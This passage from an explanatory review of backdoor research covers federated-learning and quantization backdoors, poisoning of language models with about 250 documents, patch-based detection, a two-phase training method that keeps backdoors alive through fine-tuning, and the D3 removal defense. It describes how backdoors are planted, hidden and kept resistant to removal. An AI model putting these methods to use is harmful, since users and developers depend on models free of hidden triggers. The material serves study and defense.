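One of those detectors flagged 99% of the malicious updates (along with many honest ones), and IBA still succeeded every time. The attack probably didn't depend entirely on the poisoned updates, since Dao and colleagues also found that IBA's trigger succeeded up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. The noise partly acts as an adversarial example, a change that fools even a clean model. This also complicates the claim that IBA's backdoor lasts. The benchmark counts a backdoor as alive while its success rate is above 50%, and the trigger could sometimes reach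 that level without any backdoor.

IBA also has practical drawbacks. The attacker's participants must keep training the trigger until it works well enough on their own data, which could make them miss the server's deadline, and they have to coordinate to use the same one. The assumption that an attacker controls 10% of participants is generous to the attacker. In BackFed's handwriting task, which has 3,550 participants, it means 355 compromised devices.

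The attack's success also depends on the data. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which participants exchange updates without a central server, also found that IBA beat every defense on CIFAR10, with success rates above 67%. On traffic signs, six defenses held it below 10% when every participant had a similar mix of signs. Against one of the six, M-Krum, which discards updates that lie far from the rest, IBA's success rate rose from 4.6% in that setting to 84.1% when participants had different mixes. Real participants usually have different data, so the second figure is probably the better guide.

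### Backdoors that wait for compression

Developers often shrink a model before putting it on a phone by storing its parameters with less precision. This process, called quantization, shifts each parameter slightly. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, describe backdoors that exploit this shift. They take effect only after quantization, so a customer who inspects the full-precision model finds nothing wrong with it. Earlier attacks of this type required full access to the model. Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack*, which Doan co-wrote for the computer-vision conference ECCV, showed that poisoned data can be enough. Their attacker trains a trigger generator alongside a stand-in model and needs no knowledge of the real one. They tested the attack on CIFAR10, celebrity faces and ten classes from ImageNet. Such attacks may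 be hard to use in practice. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), whose attack plants the backdoor during quantization, the researchers concede that "high technical barriers and detection risks" limit its use in the real world.

### Poisoning large language models

Doan's poisoning experiments use small networks, but other researchers have found that poisoning is also a concern for language models. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models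 were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. That is a small number for an attacker who can publish web pages. However, gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment leaves open whether so few documents could plant a more dangerous behavior, or one that survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

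## Can a backdoor be detected or removed?

A defender can try to detect triggered inputs as they arrive, or change the model so that the trigger stops working. Khoa D. Doan has worked on the first problem as a defender and on the second mainly as an attacker.

### Dropping and shuffling patches

His detection method is for vision transformers, while most of his other experiments use ResNets. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes, for example, 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds information about the patch's position, and then relates every patch to every other, much as a language model relates the words in a sentence. A ResNet instead builds up its result from small neighborhoods of pixels.

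*Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) begins by showing that vision transformers are at least as easy to backdoor as older networks. The BadNets attack succeeded 96% to 98% of the time on three datasets. The team first submitted the paper in November 2021, the year of LIRA and the Wasserstein backdoor, and it appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023.

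They then tried two ways of disturbing an image. One was to drop random patches, which often removes a small local trigger like the BadNets square. On CIFAR10 and GTSRB, clean accuracy fell only slightly even when almost half the image was dropped.

Shuffling the patches has nearly the opposite effect. Clean accuracy falls sharply, because a stop sign in scrambled pieces no longer looks like a stop sign. But a trigger that covers the whole picture, such as the faint reflection in the ReFool attack, keeps working because each patch still contains part of it.

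The detector disturbs each incoming image T times in each way and counts how often the predicted label changes:

- F_d is the number of changes under dropping.
- F_s is the number of changes under shuffling.

The defense flags an image if its count under dropping, F_d, is above the threshold k_d or its count under shuffling, F_s, is below the threshold k_s. To set the thresholds, the defender runs the same procedure on fewer than 1,000 clean images. The threshold k_d is the 90th percentile of their counts under dropping, and k_s is the 10th percentile of their counts under shuffling.

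Here is an invented case with T = 10, k_d = 2 and k_s = 4, in which the defender drops 40% of the patches each time:

| Image | Changes under dropping | Changes under shuffling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 1 | 8 | Passes |
| Stop sign with a yellow square | 5 | 7 | Flagged, because 5 > 2 |
| Stop sign with a faint reflection | 1 | 0 | Flagged, because 0 < 4 |

In the experiments, dropping about 10% of the patches gave the most consistent results. At that rate, a trigger that fits inside one patch disappears in about one trial in ten, so a defender would want more than ten trials.

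These are the results for the standard vision transformer, ViT:

| | BadNets: triggered images caught | BadNets: clean images flagged | ReFool: triggered images caught | ReFool: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 16.8% |
| GTSRB | 94.9% | 1.2% | 84.1% | 4.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 90.9% | 12.3% |

Doan and colleagues write that, against BadNets, the method wrongly flags fewer than 3% of clean images on vision transformers, but their figures show that it flagged about 35% on Tiny ImageNet. That rate is also hard to reconcile with the detection rule, because each of its two thresholds should flag at most about 10% of clean images, so together they should flag no more than about 20%.

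The method seems to suit transformers better than older networks. On a ResNet-18, it detected BadNets images about as often but raised more false alarms, and on Tiny ImageNet it detected only 12% of ReFool's images.

A company that trains its own model can also use the method to clean its data. It trains a first model on the suspect data, uses that model to flag images, removes them and trains again. Doan and colleagues assumed that this defender has no clean images for setting thresholds, so they used the strictest ones possible. They removed an image if its label changed even once under dropping or stayed the same after even one shuffle.

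After retraining, the BadNets attack succeeded about 10% of the time on CIFAR10 and 0.5% on both GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR10 has ten classes and Tiny ImageNet has 200, so the rates on those two are about chance level, and the backdoor was essentially gone. ViT's clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The main defense results cover only BadNets and ReFool, not LIRA. Shuffling might break up LIRA's image-specific noise along with the picture, and the shuffling test would then miss the attack.

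### A less favorable test

The defense did badly when other researchers tested it. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) introduced a new attack on vision transformers and tested Doan's detector against it and six other attacks on four datasets. On average, the detector caught 10.3% of triggered images and flagged 9.8% of clean ones, which is about as good as flagging one image in ten at random. Against BadNets on CIFAR10, it caught 3.4% of triggered images, compared with 90.1% in the original paper.

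The thresholds are a likely cause. In a separate experiment on ten ImageNet classes, Liu and colleagues tested a model with a WaNet backdoor on images whose patches had been shuffled. The warping trigger still worked on 83% of the shuffled images, while clean accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. Doan's defense relies on this pattern, yet the detector caught only 4.4% of WaNet's images there.

If more than a tenth of clean images keep their label through every shuffle, which seems likely at 61% accuracy, the 10th percentile is zero and the shuffling test never flags anything, because no image can change label fewer than zero times. The dropping test has a similar problem. Its threshold is set by the tenth of clean images that change label most often, and a triggered image has to change even more often to be flagged. The observation behind the defense therefore held up better than the detection rule.

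This may not fully explain the gap on CIFAR10, where clean predictions mostly stay the same when patches are dropped. The number of trials and the share of patches dropped could also matter. Liu and colleagues also had little incentive to tune a defense against the attack they were presenting.

Their attack, PASTA, exposes a more basic weakness in the detector. Its trigger works in any patch, so an attacker can put several copies in one image, and some will remain when the detector drops a few patches. On CIFAR10, the detector caught 73% of PASTA's images when the trigger was in one fixed patch and 4% when it was in ten patches. Liu and colleagues also ran LIRA on vision transformers, where it had a 100% success rate on all four datasets, but they didn't test it against this detector.

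Patch processing appears to be Doan's only method for detecting triggered inputs. The later defenses among the selected publications on Doan's website deal with adversarial examples. These defenses add random noise inside the network to confuse an attacker who queries it repeatedly to find a weakness.

### Why fine-tuning can erase a backdoor

If the defender removes the backdoor, there is no need to check every input. The simplest way to remove it is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on a small set of clean images. A neural network uses the same parameters for everything it has learned, so training on new data can overwrite older behavior, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on clean images reinforces the correct labels but not the response to the trigger, so it can overwrite the backdoor.

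How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends a lot on the attack. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR10 models on clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The success rate of the BadNets attack fell from 95% to 1.5%, but that of Blended, which uses one fixed pattern, only fell from 99.9% to 96.1%.

Zhu (2023), in *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization*, observed that ordinary fine-tuning can fail because it barely changes the weights, and that neurons with large weights tend to be involved in the backdoor. The resulting defense, FT-SAM, changes the training procedure to shrink those weights. Another method, NAD, fine-tunes a copy of the model and then uses that copy as a teacher for the original.

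### Making a backdoor hard to forget

In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024), Pham, Ta and colleagues, with Doan as senior author, approached the question from the attacker's side. They presented the paper as a talk at ECCV. The attack's goal resembles that of IBA, the long-lasting attack on federated learning, but this attacker fully controls training, as in LIRA.

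The method relies on flatness. The backdoor loss is low when triggered images reliably get the attacker's label. The model is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters barely raise this loss, and in a sharp one if they raise it a lot. Near a minimum, the increase is roughly

½ · c · d²

where d is the distance the parameters move and c is the curvature in that direction. Suppose fine-tuning moves them by 0.1. With a curvature of 200, the loss rises by 1, and the probability that the model gives the attacker's label drops from nearly 100% to about 37%. With a curvature of 2, the loss rises by 0.01 and the probability stays around 99%.

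Pham and colleagues train the model in two phases. In the first, the model learns the backdoor while being steered toward a flat region. The second phase trains only on clean data, as a defender would, but limits how far the model can drift from what it has learned. The model ends up at a point where further clean training hardly disturbs the backdoor. When a real defender later fine-tunes it, the early updates are smaller than usual, so the parameters tend to move less.

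The table shows success rates for BadNets with ordinary training and with the two-phase method. ImageNet-10 is a set of ten classes from ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Before defense | Fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 99.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR10, two-phase | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 100% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB, two-phase | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
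| ImageNet-10, ordinary | 99.4% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| ImageNet-10, two-phase | 100% | 76.5% | 74.0% | 86.3% |

On CIFAR10 and GTSRB, the defenses had no effect on the new backdoor. The backdoor was less resistant on the larger ImageNet images, especially with other triggers. For example, FT-SAM cut the attack success rate with the Blended trigger to 47%. The ordinary ImageNet-10 models are also a poor baseline, because the defenses reduced their clean accuracy from 90% to between 37% and 51%, which is too low for practical use.

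Both parts of the attack were necessary. Without the search for flatness, FT-SAM reduced the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR10 to 6%. When the attack kept that search but omitted the second phase, FT-SAM failed completely, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 3%. A customer doesn't know which method the attacker used, so trying several kinds of fine-tuning makes sense, although none of the three in the table would have helped against the full attack.

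In its talk slides, Doan's group at VinUniversity (MAIL-Research) encouraged other researchers to look for countermeasures. The group also suggested studying the risk in large language models, which companies routinely fine-tune after initial training, and using the method to make watermarks that nobody can remove.

### Moving the weights further away

The formula for the loss also suggests that a defender who can't change the curvature can still raise the backdoor loss by moving the parameters farther. In the example with a curvature of 2, moving them by 1 instead of 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by 1, as in the sharp case.

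Distance-driven detoxification, or D3, builds on the finding that ordinary fine-tuning can move a backdoored model in a useful direction but stop too early. Wei and colleagues tested models along a straight line from the backdoored parameters to the fine-tuned ones and beyond. For most attacks, the backdoor still worked at the fine-tuned point, but its success rate dropped slightly past that point, with almost no harm to clean predictions.

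D3 therefore looks for parameters as far as possible from the starting point that still classify clean images well:

maximize d(θ, θ₀), subject to clean loss ≤ ε

Here θ₀ is the backdoored parameters, θ is the new ones and ε is the largest acceptable error on clean images. In practice, D3 turns the error limit into a penalty. It measures distance only in the final layers, because moving the whole network would make it overfit the few clean images available. It also constrains the overall size of those layers' weights, since the model could otherwise move far from θ₀ just by doubling every weight in the last layer, which wouldn't change which class scores highest.

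On CIFAR10, D3 cut Blended's success rate from 99.9% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. It worked about as well with 2,500 images from an image generator, which helps a defender who has no trustworthy photographs. But when Wei and colleagues gave clean accuracy four times its usual weight, Blended's success rate rose to 23%.

They also tested D3 against an attacker who anticipates it and flattens the backdoor. These are the CIFAR10 success rates at the strongest level of flattening:

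| | No defense | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.6% | 71.2% | 54.8% | 1.2% |
| Blended | 99.8% | 82.2% | 91.9% | 2.7% |
| WaNet | 96.1% | 21.4% | 18.9% | 1.5% |

This is strong evidence that flatness alone doesn't protect a backdoor from D3, but it isn't a test of the ECCV method. Wei and colleagues modeled their attacker on "Forget-me-not", a different 2024 paper that Doan co-wrote, and their version has no second phase on clean data. It was also easier to remove with ordinary fine-tuning, which cut the flattened BadNets backdoor's success rate to 71% but left the two-phase backdoor's at 100%.

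D3 might well work against the two-phase method too, since moving the weights far enough should eventually take them out of any region where the backdoor survives. An attacker who knew about D3 would be a harder test, because they could imitate it during training, as Pham and colleagues did with fine-tuning.

### How researchers test defenses

Problems like these are common in the field. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading AI and security conferences. They found that 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The most common test attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. Only nine papers reported how well hidden the attacks were, and about 5% gave the defense's running time.

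Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses against adaptive attackers, who know about the defense. But by their own count, 58% of the papers consider one. D3's evaluation also considers an adaptive attacker. The main experiments on patch processing do not, though PASTA's repeated triggers give some idea of what such an attacker could do.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which defenses that did well on small images often failed on large ones. NAD was among the best on CIFAR-100, but on the full ImageNet it greatly reduced clean accuracy. Only Metasift, which picks out clean training data before the model is trained, kept accuracy high there (about 71%) while holding attack success below 1%. The researchers used each defense's default settings, and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they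 are.

Over ten repetitions of the same BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100, attack success rates also varied widely for more than half of the defenses. The main tables for patch processing, the two-phase attack and D3 give a single figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs.
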